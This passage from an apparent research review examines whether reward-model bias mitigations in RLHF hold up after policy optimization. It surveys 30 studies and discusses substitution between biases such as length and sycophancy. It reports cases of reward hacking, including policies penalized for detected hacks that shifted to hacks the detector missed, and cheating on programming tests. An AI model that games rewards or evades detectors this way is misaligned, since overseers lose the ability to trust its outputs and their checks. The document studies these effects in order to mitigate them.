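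Most of these differences are small, and best-of-64 selection is a rough stand-in for training. When Huang and colleagues trained policies on their corrected rewards, length-adjusted win rates were about 7 to 9.5 points higher than when they trained on the uncorrected ones. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so they can't tell whether the failures in their own test were due to substitution or overcorrection.

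### Thirty mitigation studies

Lamparth and colleagues then applied their definition of success to 30 published works on mitigating bias in preference learning. None reported enough to show that the definition was met.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Estimated true reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Estimated true reward rose, but other biases were not adequately measured | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the mitigation's effect on true reward after optimization | 13 |

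Two of the five failures are the corrections re-tested above, which also did well on some reward models. Another is a length penalty by Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who trained a policy directly on preference data. In one setting, the share of the policy's summaries that a judge preferred to the reference fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues said the drop was not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues calculate that it is. Each setting had only one training run, so neither calculation includes the variance between seeds.

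The survey shows that evidence is missing, which does not mean the methods failed. Twelve of the works found better responses after optimization, and one of them found higher length-adjusted win rates in all seven of its settings. The standard also did not exist yet, so the researchers had no reason to meet it. The missing evidence still matters for length mitigations, because confidence shifted in the length-penalty experiment and none of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimized policy's responses.

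Some newer methods target several biases at once. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticizes earlier methods for targeting a single bias or assuming that biases are linear. Mitigating more biases leaves fewer for a policy to exploit, but it doesn't make a regression on fixed data any better at predicting what the policy will do.

### Other evaluations after training

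Two other recent papers include some of the missing measurements. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tracks win rates while a policy trains on its corrected reward model, but measures sensitivity to length on fixed responses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares mitigations after RLHF on separate tests for sycophancy, length and cheating on programming tests. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of its experiments, a policy trained to exploit only sycophancy or only length also showed more of the other. If two biases rise together, reducing one might reduce both.

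The direction of such links seems to vary. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so in these data a preference for short answers would favor sycophancy. Yet their length penalty produced no clear change in sycophancy. A correlation between two biases makes substitution possible but doesn't predict whether it will happen.

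Substitution has also appeared in reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), policies penalized for detected reward hacks ended up with a high rate of hacks that the detector could not find.

Fixed tests can also err in the other direction, by finding a bias that a policy never exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on rewards with known biases. In most cases the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one fell or leveled off. In two settings no hacking appeared, and the researchers suspect that the behavior was too rare in those domains for the policy to discover. They add that longer training might have changed this. Even a test on the policy's own responses therefore applies only to the amount of training the policy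 has had.
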